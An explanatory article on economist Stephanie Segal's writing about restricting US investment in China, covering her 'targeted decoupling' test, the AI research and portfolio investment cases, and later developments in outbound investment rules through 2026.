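# Stephanie Segal on outbound investment screening for sensitive technologies

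## What is outbound investment screening, and what has Stephanie Segal written about it?

Outbound investment screening is government regulation of some of the investments that a country's own people and firms make abroad. The rules may require investors to notify the government, subject an investment to review, or ban it. The American rules mostly concern investment in China and cover only companies working on a few technologies with military or intelligence uses, chiefly semiconductors, quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has long reviewed incoming foreign investment, but it had no standing programme of this kind for American investment abroad until January 2025.

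Stephanie Segal is an economist who has worked at the US Treasury, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. While outbound investment screening was still under debate, she wrote about the underlying question of when the United States gains by cutting an economic tie with China and when it mainly hurts itself. Her most detailed work on money flows covers American purchases of Chinese shares and bonds, which Treasury's current rules mostly do not cover.

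### Four tools that overlap

To see how outbound screening differs from related US controls, suppose a firm in Shanghai designs AI chips. If it tries to buy a chip designer in California, the deal may go before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews inbound foreign investment. If it orders American design software, export controls apply, and the seller may need a licence. If the US government places it under full sanctions, Americans can do almost no business with it, whatever the product. If a California venture fund wants to invest $20 million in it, outbound rules apply. In that last case, no listed goods leave the country and no foreigner buys anything American, so the deal can fall outside both CFIUS review and export controls.

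Export controls are broader than the software example suggests. In *Senate Hearing 117-752*, a committee member explained that they can apply to a technology such as semiconductors, a use such as military intelligence, or a user such as a Chinese quantum computing company. They do not cover money itself or the business advice that comes with it. CSIS's *A New National Security Instrument*, written when the White House issued its 2023 order on outbound investment, describes the order as a response to that gap in the government's powers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), another Washington think tank, described the aim narrowly, as addressing particular investments that build up a rival's military capabilities, without imposing broad capital controls.

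Congress considered outbound investment provisions while strengthening CFIUS in 2018, but weakened or dropped them, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). *Outbound Investment Screening Would Be a Mistake*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that a screening system would expand the executive's power over foreign commerce, blur the line between economic welfare and national security, and add uncertainty for American investors in an already risky market.

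"Screening" is also a slightly misleading word for what the United States ended up with. CFIUS reviews deals one by one, whereas Treasury's outbound program bans some transactions, requires notice of others, and leaves investors to work out which rules apply to them. In *Statement for the Record*, evidence to a congressional advisory commission on China, Bauerle Danzman (2024) urged the government to keep this approach rather than build a system for reviewing deals. Some bills in Congress would have set up such a system, which people in Washington called a "reverse CFIUS".

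### What kind of money, and what kind of ban

Portfolio investment means buying shares or bonds for their return, without controlling the company or having a working role in it. For example, a pension fund is a portfolio investor if it tracks an emerging-markets index and so owns a small stake in a Chinese battery maker. Active investment covers venture capital, joint ventures and acquisitions, where the investor may sit on the board, recruit managers, introduce customers and share experience. A Chinese start-up can raise money from many sources, but it may find it much harder to replace the advice of a Silicon Valley partner who has built ten similar companies.

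*Reining in outbound investment is long overdue*, a July 2023 guest column in Semafor, makes this argument. It counts 243 American investors in 474 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2023 and treats the investors' expertise and networks as the real transfer. The count shows that the ties were extensive, but it doesn't measure how much know-how the investors passed on, which is far harder to observe. Treasury nonetheless built its program around the same idea. The Congressional Research Service quotes the department as targeting investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits", and the rules exempt publicly traded securities. Some members of Congress object that portfolio investment also supports Chinese firms in strategic sectors.

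A second choice is whether to restrict investment by company or by technology. An entity-based restriction applies to named companies, whatever technology they work on. For example, the executive order of 12 November 2020 barred Americans from transactions in the publicly traded securities of companies that the government had designated as "Communist Chinese military companies", and in derivatives or funds giving exposure to those securities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Issues Executive Order Prohibiting Investments that Finance Communist Chinese Military* (2020). A technology-based restriction, such as Treasury's program, applies to any company in a covered country that does defined technical work, even if the government has not named the company.

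A list of companies is easy to follow because investors only need to check a name, but Americans can still invest in any company that isn't on it, however sensitive its work. A technical definition covers new companies too, but it requires investors to find out what a target company does. Bauerle Danzman preferred rules written by sector and would use lists only judiciously.

American rules have tended to link how targets are identified to the kind of investment covered. The 2020 order used a list and covered portfolio investment, while Treasury's program uses technical definitions and covers mainly active investment. This link isn't logically necessary, but it matters for reading Segal because she most closely studied portfolio investment, which the 2020 order governs.

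President Trump signed the order on Chinese military companies in November 2020. In 2021, Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (NCCDA), which proposed broad government review of outbound investment. The House passed a version in February 2022, and House members introduced the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023* the following year. President Biden issued Executive Order 14105 in August 2023, and Treasury's rules under it took effect on 2 January 2025. Congress enacted the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act) in December 2025. Treasury proposed a further rule in October 2026.

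### Segal's career

Segal began her career in mergers and acquisitions at J.P. Morgan in New York. At Treasury she worked in the offices for the Western Hemisphere, South and Southeast Asia, and international monetary policy, and she advised the US executive director at the IMF. She was later a senior economist on the IMF's staff, then co-director of Treasury's East Asia office until 2017, according to the Center for Global Development. As a senior fellow at CSIS, she worked on economic competitiveness, US-China economic relations and the international financial institutions. By March 2022 she had moved to a non-resident post there, and CSIS now lists her as a former senior fellow.

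*Stephanie Segal*, her profile at the climate think tank E3G, lists her as a senior associate in its finance and resilience team in Washington. She covers the world economy and the role of the international financial institutions, work that is not closely related to China policy. She is also a non-resident fellow at the Center for Global Development and belongs to the public policy working group of the Bretton Woods Committee, an association concerned with those institutions.

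Segal's background in international finance shows in her writing on the subject. She tends to ask where money will go if one government blocks an investment.

### The early pieces, 2019 and 2020

Segal's first known piece on restricting American investment in China is *Break-through or Break-up?*, a CSIS commentary from about the start of October 2019. News outlets had just reported that the Trump administration, in the middle of a trade war, was considering removing Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Segal found this odd because American negotiators had pressed China for years to admit more foreign direct investment, which ties the two economies together, while the new proposals concerned portfolio investment and would pull them apart.

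She asked policymakers to settle three questions before acting: whether restrictions would change China's behaviour, how far the damage would spread through markets, and whether one country could achieve much alone. She saw some American leverage on the first question, because Beijing was courting foreign capital and the IMF thought that heavier weights for Chinese securities in the main indexes could bring in as much as $450 billion over two or three years. She also noticed that nobody had said what the restrictions were for. They might be meant to extract trade concessions, or to help deny finance to particular Chinese entities. Today's outbound rules are much closer to the second purpose, so her doubts about bargaining power apply to them only partly.

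Her worry about acting alone applies better to outbound screening. Segal put American holdings of long-term Chinese securities at roughly $200 billion, or 16 percent of the $1.6 trillion that China owed to foreign portfolio investors, though these rounded figures give 12.5 percent. Either way, most of the foreign money was not American. In what she called the worst case, the United States would withdraw, others would step in, and the United States would give up the Chinese market to third countries "while gaining little in return". She made the same point about tariffs and technology controls.

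Her press remarks that month also came during the trade talks. CSIS's *Global Economics Monthly* (2019) quotes her asking on Bloomberg whether something "much more fundamental and basic" than the disputed trade practices was pushing the two countries apart.

In August 2020 she returned to stock listings in CSIS's *Chinese Company Listings on U.S. Exchanges*, written with Dylan Gerstel and Olivia Negus. A group of US financial regulators had recommended delisting companies whose audit papers American inspectors could not see. The stated purpose was to protect investors, not national security. Segal and her co-authors observed that three of the group's five recommendations went well beyond audits, to fund disclosures, index providers and investment advisers, and might matter as much in the medium term if they deterred Americans from investing in China at all. They also expected little direct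 retaliation from Beijing, which might welcome companies coming home to list in Shanghai or Shenzhen. A rule can therefore reduce American investment in China even if it is not an outbound investment rule, though Chinese companies that lose their New York listings can still raise capital elsewhere.

### *Degrees of Separation*

The larger project began in spring 2020, when the pandemic was closing borders and the US relationship with China was often described as at its "lowest point" since normalisation. Segal and Gerstel published the interim report, *Degrees of Separation*, in February 2021. They examined what the United States had wanted from the relationship since President Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, and found American aims in six areas: geostrategy, economics, human rights and civil society, global rules and norms, global public goods such as a stable climate, and technology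 and innovation.

The United States first opened to China because of the Soviet Union. Commerce became the main reason for engagement after the Soviet collapse, and cooperation on global problems became a reason later still. Engagement looked sound for a long time, and Americans were slow to notice the technology leakage and economic dislocation that came with it. Talk of separation grew once China had the economic, technological and military strength to challenge the existing order.

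The interim report's main conclusion was that wholesale decoupling, a general separation of the American and Chinese economies, is "neither feasible nor beneficial" to American interests. The quotation is from the final report, *Degrees of Separation* (Segal, Reynolds and Roberts, October 2021), which also restates the reasoning. The reasoning is that separation is close to impossible because China is so large and has so many connections. Even if the United States remained the largest economy, it could not cut China off from everyone else. The final report adds that about two-thirds of all countries, including American allies such as Japan, Australia and South Korea, trade more with China than with the United States. This is the 2019 argument about third countries on a larger scale.

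The claim that separation would not be beneficial rests on the six purposes, several of which need China's participation. Any credible plan to address global emissions has to include China, and so does debt relief for poor countries, because China is their largest official bilateral lender. Segal and her colleagues also mention the old belief that economic ties lower the risk of miscalculation between the two powers, but add that events are now testing it.

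Neither reason rules out every restriction, and Segal did not claim that either did. The interim report accepted that past engagement had failed to resolve serious tensions and that some restrictions were warranted. China's size makes severing all trade unworkable, but it is much less relevant to whether to stop an American fund from backing a particular chip start-up. This reasoning leads to "targeted decoupling", Segal's term for restricting particular economic activities only where that advances US objectives. The final report sets out a four-part test for choosing which activities to restrict and applies it to AI research, genomic data and portfolio investment.

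The part of that report closest to the later policy is its review of what the Biden administration had done by autumn 2021. Segal and her colleagues note that the administration had revised the 2020 order and kept its ban on buying the securities of designated companies. They list new investment prohibitions alongside tariffs, export controls and supply-chain reviews. They suggest that together these measures could mark either a break with decades of economic engagement or its continuation on stricter terms, but do not say which.

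### Later remarks

On 30 March 2022, Segal and Matthew Reynolds presented the project to a speaker series run by the US Defense Department's Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) programme. According to SMA's *Degrees of Separation* (2022), a two-paragraph summary of the session, Segal described the rivalry as ultimately one between democracy and authoritarianism, and acknowledged that the war in Ukraine might alter some of the project's findings about how leaders take risks. The summary covers export controls, data and privacy protection, and possible sanctions if China attacked Taiwan. It does not mention outbound investment, although the House had passed its version of the NCCDA in February, but the summary is so short that the speakers may have discussed the subject anyway.

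Earlier that month, the agenda for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *12th Annual China Business Conference* listed her as moderator of a panel on China sanctions. The preceding panel, with other speakers, covered outbound regulation, and the sessions were off the record. In May 2023 she previewed the G7 summit on a CSIS podcast, *China, Ukraine, and AI at the G7 Summit*, whose published description does not mention investment. She has also testified before both chambers of Congress, but no testimony of hers on outbound investment has come to light.

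No text has been found in which she assesses the NCCDA bills, the 2023 order, Treasury's rules or the COINS Act. Her known views on restricting American investment in China date from 2019 to 2021, so any judgment of the later regime drawn from them is an inference.

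## How does Segal decide whether a tie with China should be restricted?

Segal's test applies to one activity at a time, such as joint AI research or American purchases of Chinese shares, rather than to a whole sector. Segal and colleagues wrote it because officials were adding restrictions without shared criteria, so their decisions could look ad hoc or even work against US aims. They meant it to support existing processes, such as CFIUS reviews and export controls, and did not propose a new agency.

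### The four parts

Officials first identify what could go wrong if the activity continues. Segal's team identified risks mostly from public government documents, such as the National Security Strategy and the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, with some help from outside experts.

Officials then identify the US objectives that the tie affects. The team listed 22 objectives across the six areas of American interest, from deterring aggression against Taiwan to fighting climate change. For each affected objective, they judge whether the tie's effect is positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. Most ties help some objectives and hurt others, so officials also have to rank the objectives. Work with China on clean energy, for example, may cut emissions but erode an American lead in the technology.

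If a tie is positive or neutral for US objectives, officials end the review and leave the tie unrestricted. If it is negative or ambiguous, they ask whether a restriction would work. Segal and her co-authors would restrict a tie only if doing so leads to a better outcome, so a bad rating alone is not enough. All three of their case studies went on to this second step. They had picked subjects with obvious trade-offs, so the report has no example of a tie being cleared early.

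One of the two parts of the effectiveness check is whether the United States leads in the field. A control normally protects a lead by denying a rival something it can't easily get elsewhere. If a Chinese laboratory is level or ahead, a ban on working with it also stops Americans from learning from its work, and the United States may end up isolating its own researchers. Simon and Wagner (2025) make a similar argument against current research restrictions, which they say cut off American access to the scientific frontier and visibility into it.

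Segal's second question is whether allies would join in. In 2019 she worried that other countries would take over the business that Americans give up, which can defeat a restriction even where the United States leads. Biden administration officials had said they did not expect other countries to act against their own interests, so Washington would have to persuade them.

Segal and her coauthors give no formula for combining the two halves when they lead to different conclusions. Their case on human genomic data came closest to this situation. They judged that the United States led in biotechnology but its allies had conflicting data rules, and they favored incentives to share less data with China rather than a formal ban.

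The last part is the rule of law, meaning whether the activity, and any step to restrict it, complies with US law and international obligations. The authors call this the most straightforward part and perhaps the most consequential. Companies invest more readily when rules are predictable, and legal limits on government help distinguish the United States from China.

### Overall benefit or net benefit?

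The team struggled over how to rate economic objectives. It could judge a tie by whether the United States gains from it ("overall benefit") or by whether the United States gains more than China does ("net benefit").

Suppose a joint battery project adds $10 billion to American output and $15 billion to Chinese output. If officials count overall benefit, the tie is positive because the United States gains $10 billion, and the review stops. If they count net benefit, the tie is negative because China gains $5 billion more than the United States, and they start considering restrictions. By that measure a ban would be a gain, even though it would cost Americans $10 billion, because it would cost China $15 billion.

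American policymakers traditionally assumed that China's growth also benefited the United States, and paid little attention to which country gained more. Segal and colleagues think the Trump administration's tariffs, which imposed costs on both countries, marked a change. They chose to judge ties by their overall benefit "within certain constraints", which they did not specify, but still expected pressure to show a net benefit. Net benefit is harder to estimate because it depends on how each country later uses an innovation.

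The choice of how to count gains applies only to the economic objectives. Another objective is to maintain US technological leadership, which the authors acknowledge implies winners and losers. If the battery project helps Chinese manufacturers overtake American ones, it can meet the economic objectives and still fail on leadership. So officials who rank leadership highly will count relative gains whichever method they choose for the economy.

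### The AI research case

The team chose research collaboration because American and Chinese AI researchers were already closely connected and much of their material was open. The risks it named included exports of surveillance technology, the loss of a first-mover advantage across the economy, and new weapons. It also pointed to Military-Civil Fusion, China's strategy of using civilian technology for military purposes, which makes it hard to tell commercial from military work.

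It then rated collaboration against the seven objectives it thought most affected:

| US objective | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced economic growth | Positive | Both economies gain from higher productivity |
| Shared norms for technology | Positive | Partners have to agree on standards, including ethical ones |
| Military and intelligence advantage | Negative | Partners see each other's capabilities |
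| Accepting separate data and technical standards | Negative | Joint work needs compatible systems and shared data |
| Technological leadership | Ambiguous | Each side gains data, talent and insight from the other |
| Protecting human rights | Ambiguous | It depends on how people use the results |
| Resisting authoritarianism | Ambiguous | It depends on how people use the results |

The team ranked values and technology above the other objectives, which made the overall rating ambiguous and sent the case on to the effectiveness check.

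One of these ratings looks circular. The team inferred from Biden administration policy that the United States had come to accept separate technical standards, and listed that acceptance as an objective. Nearly any cooperation with China will score badly against an objective of separation from China. Without that objective, the results would still be mixed, but the case for restriction would rest mainly on military advantage.

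The evidence from 2020 and 2021 on which country led in AI was mixed. China produced 22.4 percent of the world's peer-reviewed AI publications, against 14.6 percent for the United States, and had just passed it in journal citations, by 20.7 percent to 19.8. The United States was well ahead in citations of conference papers, and its universities and companies had jointly published nearly 8,000 papers between 2015 and 2019, about twice as many as China's. Its biggest advantage was in people, since an estimated 59 percent of top-tier AI researchers worked there, though only about 20 percent had earned their first degree there. Segal and colleagues concluded that the United States probably led, but that China and the European Union could also compete at the cutting edge.

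The evidence on allies gave even less support for restricting collaboration. The United States had signed an AI research declaration with Britain, and American and Canadian science agencies had formed a partnership. But President Macron of France and Chancellor Merkel of Germany had refused to take sides, and allies also saw the United States as a competitor in AI. They wanted to work with the Americans but would not necessarily stop working with the Chinese.

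The team therefore preferred closer research ties with allies to restrictions on research with China. The team said any government restrictions should generally "focus on end-users rather than on specific technologies". End-user restrictions usually name specific recipients, such as a company that equips the Chinese military.

Their account of what goes into AI helps to explain why. Researchers share general-purpose algorithms openly, so a ban on sharing them would be hard to enforce and would hurt American developers who rely on the same code. Talent is even harder to control without damaging American competitiveness. A list of users leaves most research unrestricted and targets recipients already known to be a problem. They were still open to some technical controls, noting that specialised software and chips are easier to control, but they added that controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms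 company, had probably pushed China to develop more of its own chip technology.

Wagner and Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, another Washington think tank, propose sorting research collaboration by field into green for low-risk work, yellow for work with manageable risks, and red for work too dangerous to share. This would suit a scientist who knows her own field well but can't investigate every partner. However, a green label doesn't show whether the partner is a hospital or a weapons laboratory, a difference Segal's approach is designed to catch.

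### What has changed since 2021

The American lead in AI has narrowed. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Chinese work made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States still produced more notable models in 2025, 50 to China's 30. But Stanford HAI also reports that in March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of China's best on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer.

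Time lags give a similar impression. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, a category in which Chinese labs are strong, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap could widen again, to as much as nine months according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, as Chinese labs face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

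The advantage Segal's team most wanted to protect, the United States' appeal to foreign talent, has also weakened. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

Collaboration has declined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million publications and date the peak of international AI collaboration to 2017–2021. They describe the years since as a "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also reports a falling share of joint American and Chinese papers. Segal's team was therefore studying collaboration near its peak.

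Under the test, a smaller lead makes a broad ban on joint research harder to justify than it was in 2021. Some other AI controls may still be useful. Officials applying the test would judge chips separately from research, and if chip controls do slow Chinese labs, that is probably because the United States and its allies still lead in chips.

### How much depends on who does the rating?

Segal and colleagues admit that naming risks, ranking objectives and judging effects are all "highly subjective". They saw this at the expert roundtables they held for each case, where people from companies and universities mostly favoured closer engagement and worried about lost innovation, while people with national security backgrounds were much warier.

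Given the AI ratings, an official who cares most about growth and shared norms could call collaboration positive and end the review there, while one who puts military advantage first would call it negative and continue. The test has no weights or threshold to settle which of them is right. The team took its own ranking from Biden administration documents, so another administration could use the same test and get a different answer.

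In this case, the disagreement may not change the result. The second official would still find a contested lead and reluctant allies, and would have trouble justifying a ban. The authors consider the effectiveness check more objective than the earlier steps because it relies more on technical knowledge of the field. But its result can still depend on which measures someone chooses. In 2020, China led on journal citations while the United States led on conference citations. The ranking can also matter again after the check. In the portfolio case, the authors allowed that values might override doubts about effectiveness for some companies.

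So the test can't settle a dispute between people who want different things from the relationship. It is still useful to them, because to apply it they have to say which objective they are protecting and why they expect a restriction to help. Segal's team made a similar claim, that the test provides a common starting point and makes decisions more predictable.

### Do existing tools already cover the danger?

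A bigger difficulty in applying Segal's work to outbound investment is the team's final finding that existing tools "go a long way in protecting national security", including inbound investment screening, export controls, end-user controls and sanctions lists. In the team's view, agreement was arguably missing on the risks and on which US objectives came first.

Emily Kilcrease (2024), a former US trade official now at CNAS, told a congressional commission in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* that some American investors supply "smart money", meaning capital that comes with management skill and industrial know-how. Her main example is a chip factory. Its owners need technical knowledge, which export controls can restrict. They also need to manage complicated supply chains, keep a skilled workforce and find a commercial strategy that survives fierce competition.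 Few companies can do all of this, and American firms are especially good at it. In her view, export controls could never be made to cover these management skills.

Venture capital raises the same problem earlier in a company's life. Kilcrease argues that because many young technology companies fail, an investor's coaching and contacts can determine whether one survives.

This answers the 2021 finding well, at least on whether a gap exists. Export controls cover some know-how, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But advice on hiring or pricing isn't controlled technology. Inbound screening doesn't apply either, and the 2020 order covers only publicly traded securities. Segal's team was also unlikely to come across the problem, because none of its three cases concerned active American investment in Chinese companies.

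The size of the gap is much less certain. Kilcrease says that the government can't see the full range of American investments in China and that existing data often don't show a Chinese company's technical capabilities. She therefore wanted investors to notify the government of a broad range of deals at first, including passive ones, and wanted bans in a few areas where she thought the danger was already clear.

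Kilcrease agrees with Segal that China can easily replace passive capital, and that controls are unlikely to work for long if other countries' investors step in. They disagree more sharply over lists of users. Kilcrease would keep such lists and extend them to private deals, but considers them insufficient alone, because officials can name a company only after it has done something wrong, and its owners can then continue through a subsidiary. With emerging technologies, officials often don't yet know who the dangerous users will be, and may not know that a start-up exists.

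## What did she find about restricting US portfolio investment in Chinese companies?

American investors held about $1.2 trillion of Chinese securities at the end of 2020, while Chinese investors held about $2.1 trillion of American ones, according to the estimates that Segal and colleagues used. The $1.2 trillion figure, from the research firm Rhodium Group, covers Chinese shares and bonds on mainland, Hong Kong and US exchanges. More than nine-tenths of it was in shares. Rhodium's estimate for 2017 was $765 billion, according to *U.S.-China Financial Connectivity and Risks to U.S. National Security*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2021 report to Congress.

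The total is six times the $200 billion Segal cited in 2019. Holdings grew, but most of the difference comes from how they are counted. Official statistics assign a security to the country where its issuer is legally registered. *Globalization and the Geography of Capital Flows* (Bertaut, Bressler and Curcuru, 2019) explains that American purchases of shares in Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent therefore don't count as investment in China, because the companies are registered in the Caribbean. Rhodium's estimate includes these shares.

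Some of this money reached Chinese companies without any investor choosing them. In 2018 the index provider MSCI added mainland Chinese shares to its emerging-markets indexes, and funds that track those indexes bought the shares automatically. The investors gained little control, because China limits foreign ownership of any publicly traded company to 30 percent.

### The risks

Segal's team named three main risks. The first was to national security, and here the team relied on Executive Order 13959, which banned US investment in Chinese military companies in November 2020. In the order, President Trump argued that China used American capital to modernise its armed forces. President Biden amended it in June 2021, replacing the label "Communist Chinese military company" with separate categories for companies in the defence sector and in surveillance technology. His administration called the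 ban "targeted and scoped". Segal and her co-authors pointed out that China's Military-Civil Fusion strategy could still bring a wide range of companies under it.

The second risk was to American values. Chinese firms had supplied the authorities in Xinjiang with technology to surveil and persecute Uyghurs, and American shareholders could be helping to finance such firms.

The third risk was to financial stability. American inspectors couldn't examine the work of Chinese audit firms, and Beijing sometimes changed the rules abruptly. In November 2020 it cancelled the stock market flotation of Ant, a financial technology company, and in July 2021 it barred school-tutoring companies from making profits. Either problem could hurt American investors, even in companies with no military connection.

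### How the team rated portfolio investment

The team judged portfolio investment positive for economic growth, fairness in the economic relationship, and climate change. It helps growth because foreign capital makes it cheaper for companies to raise money, while investors earn returns and spread their risks. The team rated it positive for fairness because Chinese companies had long used American capital markets while China restricted foreign ownership at home. That benefit depends on China opening its markets further, so it supports market access more than any particular purchase. On climate, China was expected to need more than $20 trillion in debt financing to become carbon neutral by 2060, and the team thought American investors could supply some of it and press for better environmental reporting.

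Segal and her colleagues rated US portfolio investment in Chinese companies as negative for US technological leadership, since American money could help Chinese companies competing in strategic technologies. They also rated it as negative for resisting authoritarianism, reasoning that capital for Chinese firms supports the whole economy and so strengthens the Communist Party's legitimacy. That reasoning is broad enough to count against almost any profitable trade with China. Their narrower reason, that some of the companies build and export surveillance systems, is more useful for deciding what to restrict.

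The remaining two ratings, for financial stability and human rights, were ambiguous. Investment gives Americans more insight into Chinese markets, which helps financial stability, but also exposes them to bad debts and poor disclosure. The effect on human rights depends on which companies get the money. Foreign shareholders could in theory press a company to behave better, but the team found little evidence that such pressure had affected decisions in China.

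The team gave portfolio investment three positive ratings and two negative. The negative ratings were for values and technology, which it ranked above the other objectives. It therefore called the overall effect ambiguous, although a simple count would have favoured no restriction, and went on to the effectiveness check. The restriction it considered was a ban on American portfolio investment in Chinese securities, with the 2020 order as the precedent. The assessment left out Chinese retaliation, though the team noted that matching restrictions would probably hurt American companies, since more portfolio money had historically flowed into the United States than out.

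### What happened to the delisted companies

The evidence from the 2020 order suggests that it is much easier for a ban to keep American money out of a company than to leave the company short of money.

After President Trump signed the order, the New York Stock Exchange delisted China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. All three already traded in Hong Kong. Their share prices were well below their levels at the start of 2020, but stayed stable after the exchange announced the delistings in January 2021. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that the companies had seen little practical effect and that mainland buyers had increased their holdings. China Telecom added a Shanghai listing that August. China Mobile filed to do the same, and China Unicom was reportedly considering a mainland listing for part of its business.

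Other investors could easily replace US investors in these companies, which were large and well known and whose shares already had a second market. A smaller company listed only in New York might have been hurt more. The share price data also cover less than a year, and a stable price doesn't show what a company would have had to pay to raise new money.

An American who buys an existing share pays the previous owner, not the company. The company benefits indirectly, because strong demand supports the price at which it can later sell new shares. A ban on trading therefore works mainly by making future fundraising more expensive, and only if other buyers don't step in.

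The United States did lead in stock exchanges. The two big New York exchanges had a combined market value of nearly $60 trillion, about four times that of Shanghai and Shenzhen together, and Hong Kong added roughly $6 trillion. Research linked a listing on a prestigious exchange to a higher company valuation. Segal and colleagues did not expect China to match the US exchanges for years, given its capital controls and weak rule of law. But they thought demand for a company's securities mattered more than where the securities traded, and that delistings might help China build up its own exchanges.

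### Who else could buy?

To estimate that demand, the team used shares of global wealth. Americans held about 30 percent, Chinese about 18 percent, and everyone else the remaining 52 percent. To cut a company off from global capital, Washington would need the countries holding that 52 percent to cooperate. Even if they all did, the company could still raise money from Chinese investors.

This is a rough measure, as the team acknowledged. Much wealth is in houses and other assets that owners can't quickly move into shares, and investors tend to prefer companies from their own country. But stock market values support the same conclusion. In her 2024 evidence to the congressional commission on China, Bauerle Danzman put the value of equity markets outside the United States at about $62.8 trillion. She concluded that officials should require a stronger case for restricting passive investment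 than for restricting investment that comes with expertise.

Segal's team saw little sign that allies would join a ban on portfolio investment, though it found early signs of an alliance in AI and biotechnology. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada had jointly sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, but proposals by lawmakers in allied countries to blacklist companies had won little support.

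Even if allies supported a ban, the US government would have to identify the right companies. Chinese groups often have many subsidiaries, and their ownership can be hard to trace. The Review Commission recommended in 2021 that the government list more subsidiaries, and Bauerle Danzman asked Congress in 2024 to extend the restrictions to subsidiaries that aren't publicly traded.

The government also has to defend its choices in court. By October 2021, at least two Chinese companies had successfully challenged their designation as military companies in US District Court. Segal and colleagues saw these cases as a useful check on executive power, but noted that some legal scholars wondered whether China was exploiting protections that its own courts don't offer. Because companies can sue, officials need good evidence about each one they list, which takes time to gather.

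### "The bar should be very high"

Segal and colleagues concluded that the evidence on effectiveness weighed against restrictions, but added that "values-based considerations may override economic ones, at least in specific company cases". They thought a restriction would work better if it targeted the entity itself than if it only kept the company off American exchanges. After a delisting alone, Americans can still buy the shares in Hong Kong, whereas the 2020 order applies to them wherever the shares trade. Even for an entity-based restriction, they thought "the bar should be very high", and they expected it to be hard to persuade other countries to follow. They supported delisting on regulatory grounds, to address gaps in audit inspection.

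The exception for values is hard to reconcile with the team's rule that a restriction should lead to a better outcome. If a surveillance company can replace its American shareholders, a ban does not make the people it watches any safer. A government might still not want its citizens to profit from repression, but that is a different reason from weakening the company. The team did not extend the exception to technological leadership, although it had given that objective priority too. Its evidence therefore supported a portfolio ban more strongly for a company that helps to persecute Uyghurs than for one that designs better chips.

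### American holdings since 2020

Derek Scissors, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same commission in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing* (2024) that American holdings had risen steeply before 2020 and then fallen. He used Federal Reserve estimates that trace offshore securities to the country where the company operates. The more recent figures below come from official data, which leave out Chinese companies registered offshore.

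| Date | US holdings, mainland and Hong Kong | Includes companies registered offshore? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | $516 billion | Yes | Scissors |
| End of 2020 | $1.4 trillion | Yes | Scissors |
| End of 2021 | $1.17 trillion | Yes | Scissors |
| End of 2022 | $910 billion | Yes | Scissors |
| End of 2025 | $437 billion | No | Treasury |
| May 2026 | $510 billion | No | Congressional Research Service |

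The apparent fall between 2022 and 2025 coincides with the change in how holdings are counted, so it doesn't show that Americans sold half their holdings. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) also recorded $3.07 trillion of American holdings in the Cayman Islands at the end of 2025. Some of that is investment in China, but not all of it, because Scissors reports that the largest final destination of offshore money is the United States. The newer data therefore can't show whether holdings in China are above or below their 2020 peak.

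They do show a recent increase, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) puts at $150 billion in the year to May 2026. New purchases probably explain only a small part of it. Ao, in *US investors increase buying of Hong Kong, mainland Chinese stocks*, reports that Americans bought $15 billion of those stocks in 2025. The two periods overlap only partly, but changes in market prices can easily move the total by more than $15 billion. The value of mainland holdings rose by $33 billion between March and April 2026 alone, according to FRED's *U.S. Portfolio Holdings of All Foreign Long-Term Securities* (2026).

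Scissors thinks the earlier swings were too large for prices to explain. He points out that the Shanghai index rose barely 10 percent between 2016 and 2020, while American holdings rose 166 percent. But Alibaba and Tencent, two of the most important Chinese companies for foreign investors, aren't in that index. Scissors himself says Alibaba lost $570 billion in market value after its 2020 peak. Some of the rise and fall in holdings surely came from investors moving money in and out, but his comparison can't show how much.

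### The case for restricting portfolio money anyway

Scissors accepts that a dollar of portfolio investment is less valuable to China than a dollar of direct investment, but he still wants portfolio flows covered because they are much larger and nobody in Washington knows what they fund. Treasury publishes no breakdown by sector, so the money could be going to "surveillance or shoes". In 2021 the Review Commission asked Congress to require such data, including data on money routed offshore. Without it, Segal's negative rating for technological leadership is based on a plausible risk of unknown size.

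He would also define the restrictions by technology. He thinks a list of companies won't work, because the Chinese state can move assets from a sanctioned firm to another. Segal's team had noticed the same problem with subsidiaries but still preferred to target entities.

Scissors estimates the cost by supposing that the government had barred half of the increase in holdings between 2017 and 2020, and that investors had lost three percentage points of return as a result. He puts the loss at not much more than $3 billion a year. But by his own figures, half of the increase is about $440 billion, and three percent of that is about $13 billion a year. His lower figure is right only if the calculation uses one average year's increase. Even $13 billion is small for the American economy, and he doubts investors would lose anything, since the Shanghai index was lower in April 2024 than in January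 2010, while the S&P 500 had more than quadrupled.

That weakens Segal's positive rating for growth, at least on the investors' side, but it doesn't answer her objection about effectiveness. Scissors says that curbing American support for dangerous Chinese work could save whole industries and even reduce American war casualties, but a ban can have those benefits only if Chinese companies struggle to replace the money.

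### Does the finding carry over to venture capital?

Segal's argument about portfolio investment applies only partly to venture capital, even leaving aside the know-how that venture investors can bring. Venture capital normally goes directly to the company, which uses it to pay engineers or build a prototype. A ban on venture investment can therefore remove money the company was about to spend, whereas a ban on trading China Mobile shares changes who owns them.

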